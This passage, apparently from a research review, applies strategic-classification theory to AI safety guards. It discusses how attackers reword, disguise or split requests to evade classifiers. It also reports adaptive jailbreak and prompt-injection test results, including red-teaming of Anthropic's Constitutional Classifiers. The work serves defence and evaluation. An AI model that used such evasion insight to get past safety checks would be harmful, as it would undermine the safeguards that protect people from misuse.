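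If the label is instead the harm that the assistant's reply makes possible, the requested content causally affects the label. For a user with fixed intentions and skills, asking for different content changes the possible harm, but rewording the request without changing the reply does not. This is a causal argument for judging how much a reply would help someone do harm, the approach that Yuan and colleagues describe.

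In Góis and colleagues' terms, the sender's intent is then the hidden factor. Some content is harmless whoever receives it, and some is harmful only if the recipient means to misuse it. A guard that allows only the first kind never gives an attacker anything dangerous, however determined he is, because he can get past it only by asking for harmless content.

Benign users pose a difficulty because the proof of zero error requires everyone in the ambiguous range to move out of it. A borrower can do that by earning more, which also makes him a better borrower, but a nurse who needs to know the exact dose at which a drug becomes lethal can only do it by giving up the question. Suppose 95 benign users and 5 malicious ones ask for the same dangerous detail, and 80 of the benign users would be content with general advice. A content rule then withholds the detail from all 5 malicious users, but also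 from the 15 benign users who need it.

In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) assume that people who acquire new features become as likely to have a good outcome as those who had them from the start. For a single feature, they prove that the best threshold then lies between the one that ignores gaming and the one that treats every change as gaming. In Braverman and Garg's example of 100 scores, the threshold had to be 52 to keep out unqualified people who raised their scores, but 50 would be perfect if reaching 50 made those people qualified. An operator who made the same assumption about wording would set the threshold too low, because learning to write like a nurse does not make a poisoner harmless.

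Content is also harder to observe than income. A guard on the input has to infer it from the words, so its estimate is itself a feature that users can manipulate by disguising the request. Disguise is harder when the guard also reads the reply, but users can still evade it by splitting the task into parts.

Someone also has to establish which content causes harm. Guard developers mostly train on labels that describe how a request reads, and Miller and colleagues' theorem implies that such labels alone can't be used to determine what causes harm. Experts can judge whether an answer would help an attacker, or researchers can test whether people with the answer do better at a harmless version of the task. Either method would be slower than labelling prompts but would not have to be repeated for every new wording.

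### Giving wording less weight

As long as some attackers don't disguise their requests, wording carries information, and an operator may not want to ignore it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, calculate how much weight such a feature should get. Each person has a natural score η, which they would show if the score didn't matter, and a gaming ability γ. They show

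x = η + mβγ,

where β is the weight the rule puts on the score and m is how easy the score is to manipulate. The decision is y = βx + β₀, and the operator wants it to be as close as possible to η, measured by the squared error. For an assistant, η could be how innocent a person's request would look without any gaming, and y could be how much detail the assistant gives.

If m = 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, the average loss under the best β₀ is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the loss from underrating real differences between people, and the second is the loss from gaming.

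| How the operator chooses the weight | Weight β | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fit to data from before anyone games | 1 | 1.00 |
| Retrain until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Minimise the loss, allowing for gaming | 0.59 | 0.29 |

An operator who fits the rule to old data does no better here than one who ignores the score. Retraining removes most of the loss, but it stops at a weight of 0.68, which is too high. At that weight, the rule makes the best use of the data it receives, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no damage to the predictions, but it reduces gaming and so makes the data more informative. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always below any positive weight at which retraining settles. The biased coin with negative ε was an example of this general result.

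The operator then has to keep the weight at 0.59. People game less at that weight, so the new data look more reliable, and a regression on them gives a weight of 0.74. An automatic retraining pipeline would adopt the new weight and undo the improvement.

The loss comes from differences in gaming ability. If everyone inflated their score by the same amount, the operator could subtract that amount. These differences are probably large for prompts, since some users have practised on the classifier and others don't know it exists.

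The best weight also falls as manipulation gets easier. Let k be m times the spread of gaming ability, divided by the spread of natural scores. The table has k = 1. At k = 10 the best weight is about 0.16 and the loss about 0.77, so even the ideal rule extracts little from the score. As k grows without limit, the weight goes to zero. (If people with low natural scores are the keenest gamers, as attackers may be, and k is small, the best weight can exceed 1. Gaming then squeezes the scores together, and a higher weight spreads them out again. This can't happen once k is above one half.)

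The same logic applies to decisions based on several features, though the proofs cover only one. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a credit score should put more weight on the length of a borrower's history and less on how much of the current credit limit is in use, if the history is harder to manipulate. Björkegren and colleagues have tried adjusting weights in this way with real people in Kenya. A request classifier could put less weight on tone, stated profession and suspicious vocabulary, and more on the content requested or the account's record. Building up a year of ordinary use takes much longer than falsely claiming to be a nurse, unless the attacker buys an old account.

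The model fits a guard imperfectly because it assumes linear decisions. It roughly describes an assistant that gives gradually less detail as a request looks worse, but not one that either blocks or allows. With a hard threshold, putting less weight on wording helps only if the other features can decide the case. The advice also assumes that people respond to this particular operator. If the same disguises circulate for every assistant, an operator with few users will barely reduce gaming by relying less on wording, and will lose some accuracy. Frankel and Kartik make this point about colleges that use test scores. A single college has little reason to put less weight on scores, although all colleges would choose better students if they did so together.

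### Hiding the classifier

Keeping a decision rule secret makes its threshold harder for users to aim for, but it can also raise the error rate of a classifier designed to withstand gaming. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a model where users estimate the rule from examples of other people's features and outcomes. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when users respond to their estimate minus the error rate when they respond to the real rule.

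In the example of 100 scores, a threshold of 52 accepts qualified people who start at 50 and 51 only if they raise their scores. If the person at 50 thinks the threshold is 51, she spends effort to gain one point and is still rejected. People who raise their scores stop exactly where they think the threshold is, so even a small misjudgement can leave many of them below the actual threshold.

Ghalme and colleagues tested this with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, using the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues and simulated responses. Hiding the rule raised the classifier's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few examples and still by about 4 when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few examples, the classifier rejected roughly half of the qualified ones it would have approved if they had known the rule. One applicant would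 have been approved without changing her application, but nearly all her contacts on the site had been refused. She concluded that she had to change it, and the change got her rejected.

Most of this loss comes from the raised threshold, so secrecy can do less harm to a guard whose threshold isn't set on the assumption that benign users will reword their prompts. Every applicant whose result changed because of secrecy went from approval to rejection, so secrecy benefits the operator if most of those applicants are unqualified. For a guard, that depends on whether attackers or benign users learn the rule faster. Attackers have the advantage, because they can send hundreds of test prompts while an ordinary user might try twice. Secrecy therefore works best against casual attackers and in the first weeks after the rule changes, and it isn't available for guards with downloadable weights.

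### Accepting people at random

In the earlier example with two scores, where moving from 1 to 2 takes effort equal to half the value of acceptance, every fixed rule classified only half the population correctly. Braverman and Garg improve on this with a randomized rule that accepts everyone who shows a 2 and a random half of those who show a 1. Moving up now raises the chance of acceptance by only a half, which just offsets the effort, so nobody moves and the rule classifies 75% of people correctly.

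They prove that under costs like these, there is always a most efficient rule that gives nobody a reason to move. Given any rule, the operator can calculate the most each person could gain from it, which is the chance of acceptance after a move minus the cost of the move, and then accept that person with that probability on their current features. The effort qualified people save makes up for their lower chance of acceptance, and unqualified people are accepted no more often than before. The proof gives effort the same weight as accuracy, and the result can fail if the operator gives effort less weight.

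The owner of such a random rule has a reason to break it. Since nobody has changed their score, rejecting everyone who scores 1 would classify everyone correctly. But if people expect the owner to do that, everyone with a 1 moves to 2, and accuracy falls back to 50%. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule gives its owner the same incentive.

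If rewording takes no effort, the lottery can remove the incentive to reword only by accepting every wording with the same probability. Let f(x) be the probability that the guard accepts wording x, and measure effort as a fraction of the answer's value. Users have no reason to change x into y if f(y) − f(x) is never more than the effort required. When that effort is zero in both directions, neither f(x) nor f(y) can exceed the other, so f must equal a constant p. If any rewording takes effort worth a tenth of the answer's value, the probabilities can differ by at most ten percentage points.

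If every user has the same probability p of getting through on each try, the system refuses the same share of benign and malicious users, and it refuses fewer of both if they can retry. With a fresh draw each time, a user who makes n tries gets through with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.2, the chance is 20% for a user who gives up after one try and 89% for one who tries ten times. An operator can instead make one draw for each account and question, but attackers with several accounts still get several draws.

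Braverman and Garg have one example that seems to be an exception. Qualified and unqualified people can adopt each other's features for free, and both can move to a third set of features at a cost of 0.9. The rule always accepts the third set, accepts the unqualified people's features with probability 0.1, and never accepts the qualified people's features. The qualified people then move to the third set and the unqualified people don't. But the qualified people could get the same net gain of 0.1 by copying the unqualified people for free. They move to the third set only because people in the model choose the highest chance of acceptance among all the moves worth making. If they maximized net gain instead, they would be indifferent between the two moves, so the example gives little reason to expect such a rule to work for prompts.

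Noise can remove the owner's temptation to break a promise. In the two-score example, suppose that the score the owner sees is wrong a quarter of the time. Moving up from 1 to 2 then raises the chance of appearing as a 2 from 25% to 75%. This gain again only equals the cost of moving, so nobody moves. The owner's best rule is to accept those who appear as a 2, which is right 75% of the time. This matches the lottery's accuracy without requiring the owner to keep a promise. Braverman and Garg argue that restricting information is easier to commit to than ignoring it. An operator could restrict information by showing the guard a paraphrase of each prompt. But if rewording has no cost, the noise has to hide the wording completely, and the guard then judges only the content that survives the paraphrase.

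### What honest users pay

Most of these rules, and the raised threshold too, protect the operator partly by making benign people work harder. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define a measure of this called social burden. For each qualified person, they take the lowest cost at which that person could be accepted, which is zero for those who already pass. The social burden B(f) is the average over all qualified people:

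B(f) = E[lowest c(x, y) with f(y) = accept | the person is qualified].

In the example of 100 scores, with 51 qualified people, raising the threshold from 50 to 52 increases the burden from 0 to about 0.02 and reduces errors from two to none. At 53, the burden doubles and there is one error again. Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever looking more qualified takes more effort. Between the threshold that ignores gaming and the one that is most accurate after gaming, any gain in accuracy raises the burden. They argue that institutions should often choose a threshold in this range. Above the most accurate threshold, accuracy falls and the burden keeps rising.

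Góis and colleagues object that a demanding rule can leave people better off if it steers them away from a bad outcome. For example, a borrower who games the rule to get a mortgage may later lose the house. This argument doesn't apply to request classifiers, because an attacker who gets a harmful answer has what he wanted, and a benign user gains nothing from having to rephrase.

The burden may also fall unequally. In a hypothetical example, a guard wrongly refuses 50 people in each of two groups of 1,000 benign users. One group writes in its first language and the other in its second. For each refused user, a full answer to the original prompt is worth 4, and an answer to a reworded prompt that the guard accepts is worth 3.6. Rewording the prompt takes 0.5 units of effort in a first language and 3 in a second. The operator then tightens the guard, which doubles the effort for everyone.

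| Group | Cost of acceptance per refused user | Response | Cost after tightening | Response after tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | reword | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 | reword |
| Second language | 0.4 + 3 = 3.4 | reword | 0.4 + 6 = 6.4 | give up |

Both groups have a false-refusal rate of 5%, but the social burden per benign user is 0.045 in the first group and 0.17 in the second. An operator who compares only refusal rates would miss this gap. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes the general point that accepting qualified people at equal rates does not guarantee a small gap in burden.

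After the guard is tightened, the 50 second-language users, the benign users for whom rewording takes the most effort, lose the whole answer. Social burden rises to 0.32 because it includes the effort that acceptance would require, even if nobody makes it. Braverman and Garg's cost of strategy includes only the effort people actually make, so it falls to zero for this group. An attacker who writes fluently and gains 4 from the accepted version still has a net gain of 3 after subtracting 1 for the effort of rewording, so the stricter guard does not stop them.

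Milli and colleagues find the same tendency in their setting, where the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups widens as the institution becomes more accurate. Subsidies meant to narrow this gap by making it easier for the disadvantaged group to adapt can sometimes leave that group worse off, a result Braverman and Garg attribute to Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019). An institution that expects more people to adapt may raise its threshold. For an assistant, the subsidy could be a refusal message that explains how to rephrase. It would help the second-language users in the table most, since they have the most effort to save, but attackers would read it too. Advice on which content the assistant can provide is safer than advice on wording, and vetting professionals in advance spares them the need to reword.

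### Which rules need rewording to be costly

The table ranks the rules from the most to the least dependent on the cost of rewording.

| Rule | What has to be costly for users | What happens if rewording is free |
|---|---|---|
| Accept at random | Changing the wording | Every wording gets the same chance, and persistent users get through |
| Hide the classifier | Each failed try | It delays attackers until one of them finds and shares a wording |
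| Give wording less weight | Changing the features that replace it | Wording gets no weight, and the other features decide |
| Judge the content | Giving up the harmful content | It still works, if the guard recognises the content in any wording |

Random acceptance is slightly less robust than keeping the decision rule secret. Under random acceptance, two wordings' chances of being accepted can differ only by as much as the effort of switching between them. With a secret rule, the operator can penalize failed attempts even when rewording takes no effort, for example by suspending accounts after several refusals. Such suspensions also punish benign users who are trying to explain themselves.

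Down-weighting a prompt's wording relies on rewording being hard for attackers only to the extent that the classifier still uses wording. It helps an operator who has better signals, but it does little for a guard model that receives a single prompt and was trained mainly on prompt style. Judging content doesn't rely on rewording being hard. It is weaker when the content is disguised, when a task is split across requests, and when benign users need exactly what attackers need.

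## Experiments on gamed classifiers outside language models

Most experiments on gamed classifiers simulate the gaming, because real responses are hard to observe. The main exception is a field experiment in Kenya in which researchers paid people to fool a classifier of their phone use. Other evidence comes from email that spammers wrote to get past other filters, from simulated spammers and borrowers, and from advice that language models gave on request.

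### Classifiers that anticipate the spammer

Brückner and Scheffer tested their spam filters on four collections of real email, each containing 75,000 to 170,000 messages. One collection spanned seven years. They trained every filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the 4,000 oldest in a collection, then ran it on all the later mail in date order. They repeated the training with 20 different samples. The filters' only input was which words a message contained.

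Three of the filters were trained by solving the Stackelberg game, each with a different assumption about the sender. The hostile sender wanted the filter to make mistakes. The greedy sender wanted every message to get the lowest possible spam score. The practical sender also wanted low scores, but gained little from lowering the score of a message that would already get through. All three were also penalized for changing messages.

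The researchers compared the filters at 20 points in each collection, 80 in total, and counted the statistically significant differences in F1. The filter built for the practical sender beat a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that ignores gaming, at 69 points and lost at 6. It beat the filter built for the hostile sender at 48 points and lost at 9, which supports modeling senders as practical rather than hostile.

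The counts show how often a filter did better than the others, but not by how much. In a collection covering only about three months, most of the filters did about equally well. In mail from a commercial provider, the advantage of allowing for gaming shrank as training messages increased, so part of that advantage may come from being cautious when there is little data.

The later mail contains real adaptation, since spammers kept changing their messages to get past the filters of the day. But none of them had seen the filters in this experiment. The results therefore show that a filter designed to account for gaming performs better on later mail, but they don't show whether it would withstand a spammer who studied it. The order of moves hardly mattered, as a filter designed for simultaneous moves won 14 comparisons against the one built for the practical sender and lost 16. This may be because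 the spammers couldn't see the filters, since moving first should help most against an opponent who can.

The solved games also predict how senders would edit their messages. When the penalty for editing was low, the practical sender added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and removed 17.6, but added 1.4 to each legitimate message and removed 1.6. The penalty was the same for both kinds of message, but legitimate mail changed less because the filter already let most of it through. Benign prompts should also change less than harmful ones, except where a guard often refuses them.

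Hardt and colleagues tested their threshold algorithm on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending and reviewing places. Half of the posts were spam. They used the 15 most informative of 60 features and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1. Because most of the features are technically easy to change, they set costs to reflect the revenue a spammer would lose by changing them. For each standard deviation of change, removing links or phone numbers cost 1, because the post would bring in less business. Gaining followers also cost 1, while writing more words or using more capital letters cost only 0.1. A spammer willing to lose up to 1 unit of revenue could therefore cut links by about one standard deviation or lengthen the post by about ten.

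These costs were added linearly, which puts any classifier that ignores them at a great disadvantage. A spammer who gains followers and adds links in equal measure pays nothing, because the revenue from the links cancels the cost of the followers. If a classifier rewards followers more than it penalizes links, the spammer can get any post accepted by adding enough of both. To make the comparison fairer, Hardt and colleagues added a term to the true costs that grew with the square of the total distance moved, which makes large changes expensive. The cost function their algorithm assumed lacked this term and had the wrong coefficients. In one set of runs, the assumed cost vector pointed about 23 degrees away from the true one.

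Even with these errors, the algorithm was more accurate than a linear SVM once there was a little gaming. Mixing the SVM's own weights into the assumed costs often gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming. At one extreme, the mixture keeps the SVM's weights and only shifts its threshold, as in Braverman and Garg's example of raising the threshold from 50 to 52. An operator could try shifting the threshold of an existing guard without retraining it.

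Of these experiments, this one has the cost function best suited to prompts, because it counts what the sender loses by changing a message. But the gaming was simulated, and Hardt and colleagues call their coefficients "rather arbitrary". The experiment shows that the algorithm tolerates moderate errors in the cost function if spammers respond roughly as the model assumes, but it doesn't show that they do. A guard's operator would also have to find features of a request that attackers can't give up without losing part of the answer. A request for a specific quantity or a missing step might qualify, but the choice of verb would not.

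### Retraining in simulated populations

Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that uses logistic regression to predict which loan applicants will default. The applicants' starting features came from a public dataset, and a formula determined how they responded to the model. Each applicant gained in proportion to the fall in their predicted risk, minus a penalty that grew with the square of the change in their features, divided by the sensitivity ε. Their best response was to shift each feature they could change by ε times its weight in the model. For example, if a feature had a weight of 0.5 and ε was 0.1, every applicant shifted it by 0.05 in the favorable direction. These shifts did not affect whether the applicants would default.

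The bank's model settled after a few rounds of retraining when ε was small but failed to converge when ε was large. This is the pattern the convergence theorem predicts. But ε was a setting of the simulation, so the value at which retraining failed is weak evidence of where real borrowers or users of an assistant would fall. The simulated applicants also responded smoothly to the model, unlike attackers who face a hard block.

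Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, simulated a much harder case. Three behaviors predicted the right decision, but the most informative one was also the easiest to change, and some people were ten times better at gaming than others. The table shows the average squared error of several rules. Each retrained rule used data from all earlier rounds, and the "robust" rule anticipated how people would respond.

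| Rule | Error if nobody games | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained 3 times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Retrained 100 times | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Robust, costs known | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| Robust, costs misjudged | 6.9 | 10.8 |

Retraining eventually did almost as well as the robust rule, but only after two rounds with very poor results. In the last row, the estimated costs were twice the real ones and left out how changing one behavior affects the cost of changing another. The rule based on these estimates was still far better than the first two, and two rounds of retraining then cut its error to 2.5. So a rough cost estimate can be a useful starting point even if an operator plans to retrain.

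When the simulated operator retrained only on the latest round, the rule kept alternating between a high and a low weight on the behavior that was easy to change. The two-wording cycle came from a hard block, but this rule had no threshold, which shows that strong enough responses can also cause cycling under a smooth rule. Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to show how standard methods can fail, so the size of the errors doesn't indicate how large they usually are. The middle column also shows that if nobody had gamed the robust rule, its error would have been more than 30 times that of ordinary regression.

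### People paid to game a classifier in Kenya

For the field experiment, Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, such as when they called or texted, but not what they said. The app imitated Kenyan lending apps that set credit limits from phone data. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app inferred about them.

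The experiment measured people's costs before testing any rule on them:

1. In some weeks, participants got no reward for changing their behavior, which revealed how they naturally used their phones.
2. In other weeks, the app offered each participant a randomly chosen payment for a single behavior, such as 3 shillings for every text sent. The response revealed the cost of changing that behavior.
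3. The researchers used these costs to calculate a robust rule for each trait they wanted to predict, and fitted a standard rule that ignored gaming. Each rule used at most three behaviors.
4. They then offered up to 1,000 shillings (roughly $10) to participants whom the app judged to be, for example, high earners. Chance decided which rule a participant faced and whether the app disclosed its formula.

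Step 2 assumes that changing a behavior by x costs ½cx². Someone paid β per unit will then change it by β/c, so a larger response to the same payment means a lower cost. A payment of one US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week. The same payment for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only half a person. People at the 90th percentile of skill found gaming 2.5 times easier than those at the 10th.

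High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, so the standard rule for income paid 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule still paid 0.54 cents for each outgoing call, but deducted only 0.11 cents for each outgoing text, because people can easily send fewer. Frankel and Kartik would also put less weight on a feature that is easy to manipulate. The robust rule also replaced incoming texts with evening texts.

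The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars across three traits: income, intelligence and overall phone activity. The average payment was about $3.

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Robust | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Among participants who knew the formula, the robust rule's error was 13% lower than the standard rule's. Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, while the disclosed robust rule's error was only 8% higher than that of the hidden standard rule. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the paper, revises the 8% figure to 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. This comparison slightly understates how much disclosure raises error, because the robust rule also did better than the standard one when both were hidden. Compared with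 its own hidden version in the table, the disclosed robust rule's error was 13% higher.

This is good evidence that measuring costs can produce a better rule for real people who game it, but the gain is modest and rests on a few hundred person-weeks for each rule. For two of the three traits, the rules also had little predictive power to lose. Before anyone gamed the rules, three phone behaviors explained about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% of the variation in intelligence, compared with 62% of the variation in phone activity.

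The results on secrecy are less certain, because the average changes in behavior were all small enough to be due to chance. Participants who had to guess what the app associated with high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the standard rule rewarded. Those who saw the formula moved in the rewarded direction. Participants with a hidden rule also got no feedback until the weekly payment arrived, whereas someone who sends a prompt usually finds out within seconds whether the assistant has refused.

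Other differences make prompts harder to defend. The payments rose gradually with the score, so the experiment provides little evidence about a guard that either blocks or allows. No participant had a harmful aim, and each had a week to earn a few dollars, whereas a determined attacker can work for months and share what he learns. The researchers partly allowed for such learning by using focus groups to find the best ways to change each behavior and discussing these with participants beforehand. The largest difference is that calls and texts are separate actions that an experimenter can reward one at a time, while a single rewording of a prompt can change its tone, vocabulary and apparent purpose together. An operator could still adapt the method by paying testers to lower a guard's score through one kind of change, such as claiming a profession, and measuring how much less useful the answer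 becomes.

### Predicting responses without an experiment

Few operators will run an experiment of this size, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 177 people, including researchers with PhDs and American online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for various phone behaviors. The costs implied by these predictions were too low overall, but they had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. The respondents could tell fairly well which behaviors are easier to change. That is most of what an operator needs to know to decide which behaviors to give less weight.

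Answers to hypothetical questions gave less precise estimates than the experiment. An appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports that the cost coefficient for making a call was about 14 times that for sending a text in the experiment, but only 1.4 times in the survey. The survey was still useful for the income rule. If participants knew the formula, the researchers' model predicted an error of $3.88 for the standard rule, $3.64 for a robust rule based on the survey and $3.59 for one based on the experiment. The survey-based rule therefore achieved about four fifths of the improvement of the experiment-based rule. For the intelligence rule, the survey brought no improvement, though even the costs measured in the experiment reduced the predicted error by only about a cent. These are predictions from the fitted model, and nobody has tested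 the survey-based rules on real people.

Language models can also substitute for observing people. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) had language models advise simulated people with varied profiles on how to get a better decision in five settings, including hiring, lending and school admissions. They compared this advice with the best responses that theoretical models predict. The two usually changed scores in the same direction, but the advice tended to raise scores by less than the maximum and to spread effort more evenly across features.

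This comparison involves no human behavior, so it can't show whether the theory or the language models describe people better. It is still relevant to people who ask a language model for help, as an applicant may when revising a CV or an attacker when rewording a refused prompt. Qualified people who follow advice that falls short of the best response can miss a raised threshold, as they can when the rule is hidden. An attacker who gets equally imperfect advice also fails at first, but he can show the language model the refused version and ask for another.

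## Controlled tests of safety classifiers against users who adapt

In an adaptive test, testers change their requests in response to the classifier. Attackers do a crude version of this when they revise a refused request and send it again. A static test uses a fixed set of requests written without regard to the classifier being tested. The scores that developers publish for guards such as Qwen3Guard and HaloGuard come from static tests.

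### Why the order of moves matters for testing

Users move second in the Stackelberg game, so the error rate after they respond is the one that matters. A static test measures the error rate before they respond, which can rank classifiers in the opposite order. In Braverman and Garg's example of 100 scores, a static test would show no errors at a threshold of 50 and two at 52, but after people respond, there are two errors at 50 and none at 52.

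Adaptive tests are also limited, because testers may not find the best response. Their success rate is a lower bound on what attackers with more time or skill could achieve, so it means little unless the evaluators also report how hard the testers tried.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test on the same guards. The tests used HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and two automated attackers that revise their prompts after seeing the assistant's responses. The table shows how often attacks on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded.

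| Attack | No guard | With Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests (static) | 25.9% | 2.8% |
| Requests disguised in advance (static) | 25.6% | 8.2% |
| X-Teaming (adaptive) | 50.0% | 39.9% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (adaptive) | 98.0% | 97.9% |

In the static tests, the guard stops between two thirds and nine tenths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Against the adaptive attackers, it stops a fifth of X-Teaming's attacks and almost none of AutoDAN-Turbo's. Some of the difference arises because the adaptive attackers get several tries at each request, but real users can also try more than once. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported a similar pattern across 12 published defences, most of which failed once attackers adapted to them.

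Developers still publish results from tests in which users don't adapt. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a small probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and report an F1 of 99.1% on the WildJailbreak dataset, using only its plain requests and not its disguised ones. They list robustness to attack as future work. Attackers can learn about the probe from refusals, as with any hidden classifier, because the prompt determines the activations it reads. The paper, however, argues that a probe is hard to counter because attackers can't see those activations.

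Evidence from prompt injection needs separate treatment because the user is honest, and an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that the assistant reads while doing the user's task. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared each defence's worst result under static attacks with its worst under adaptive ones. Averaged over two models, the attack success rate was 15.8 percentage points higher under adaptive attacks. Some of that difference may come from the choice of cases, since they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases.

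Their own defence checks whether the assistant's next action serves the user's task, and it kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10%. This check requires a task that the operator can trust, which a request-intent classifier lacks because the user may be the attacker. The classifier's job is easier in one respect, because it can refuse the request, whereas a defence against injection must also let the assistant finish the honest user's task.

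### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its assistant, Claude, from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generated prompts and replies for each kind. The developers then translated, paraphrased and disguised these to add variety, and trained two classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the prompt, and the other checks the reply as Claude writes it and can stop it partway.

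The forbidden categories describe information and help, not the sender's purpose, so the system is closer to judging content than intent. Content was the basis for classification that depended least on rewording being difficult.

Sharma and colleagues red-teamed a prototype by having people attack it. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A model graded the answers, counting those with at least half as much relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards.

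The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard, but none answered more than five in as much detail as the unguarded model. The best tester reached six at that stricter standard, even with all of that person's reports combined.

The prototype that produced these results refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, too much for any commercial assistant. A later version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the assistant. In a test with about 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

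That last test used a fixed set of prompts, though some were designed to get past classifiers. So human testers spent thousands of hours attacking one system, and the low refusal rate was measured on another. Sharma and colleagues also replayed some of the testers' prompts against an improved version and found that fewer succeeded, but they point out that the testers hadn't written those prompts to defeat that version.

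Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post, reports an adaptive test held as a public demonstration in February 2025. In it, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. A broadly similar amount of effort had not produced a universal jailbreak against the prototype.

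### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* after further testing revealed weaknesses. The earlier classifier for replies was not given the prompt, so it missed harm that was apparent only when the two were read together. The replacement, an "exchange classifier", evaluates the reply in the context of the prompt. It withstood attacks better but needed 50% more compute.

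To save compute, the system has a smaller classifier read every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a larger classifier. False alarms at the first stage do little damage because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the assistant's own activations, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines the scores from both stages. The probe's scores and the larger classifier's scores differ more than those of two external classifiers do, so an attack that gets past one stage is less likely to get past the other.

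The next table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is a method that gets a system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. A universal jailbreak here means a method that does this for all eight. Compute use is relative to the earlier design.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Time the finders reported | Traffic refused | Compute cost |
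|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 27 hours on average for four universal jailbreaks | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours for one universal jailbreak | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average, none universal | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours, not universal | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in compute is easy to measure. If the earlier design increased the compute needed to run the assistant by about a quarter, as Sharma's did, the final one increases it by less than 1%.

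The evidence on robustness is weaker. Testers found 13 vulnerabilities in the earlier design and 1 in the final system, but a split at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time even if the final system were no more robust. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs as a group. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on them, against 13 in 695,000 on the earlier design, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time. Both calculations overstate the certainty because they treat attempts as independent, when one person's attempts build on each other. The researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions between rounds.

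Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the original paper. But their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the reduction came before the new architecture. At 0.05%, the system refuses 500 requests per million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. If it prevents one serious misuse per million requests, it is worth having when that misuse is worse than 500 false refusals, as help with a chemical weapon clearly would be.

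Even the bounty programme didn't show what the most capable attackers could do. None of its participants found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Hours of testing as an estimate of manipulation cost

Hours of red-teaming give an estimate of e(y), the effort of finding and writing an accepted text, which the theory otherwise has to assume.

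Dividing all participants' hours by the number of successes gives an estimate of about 3,700 hours per universal jailbreak for the public demonstration and 1,736 hours per high-risk vulnerability for the final system. An average based on one success is very rough, and a 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from about 310 to 68,000 hours. Testers of the prototype found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, which is compatible with an average as low as 1,600 hours.

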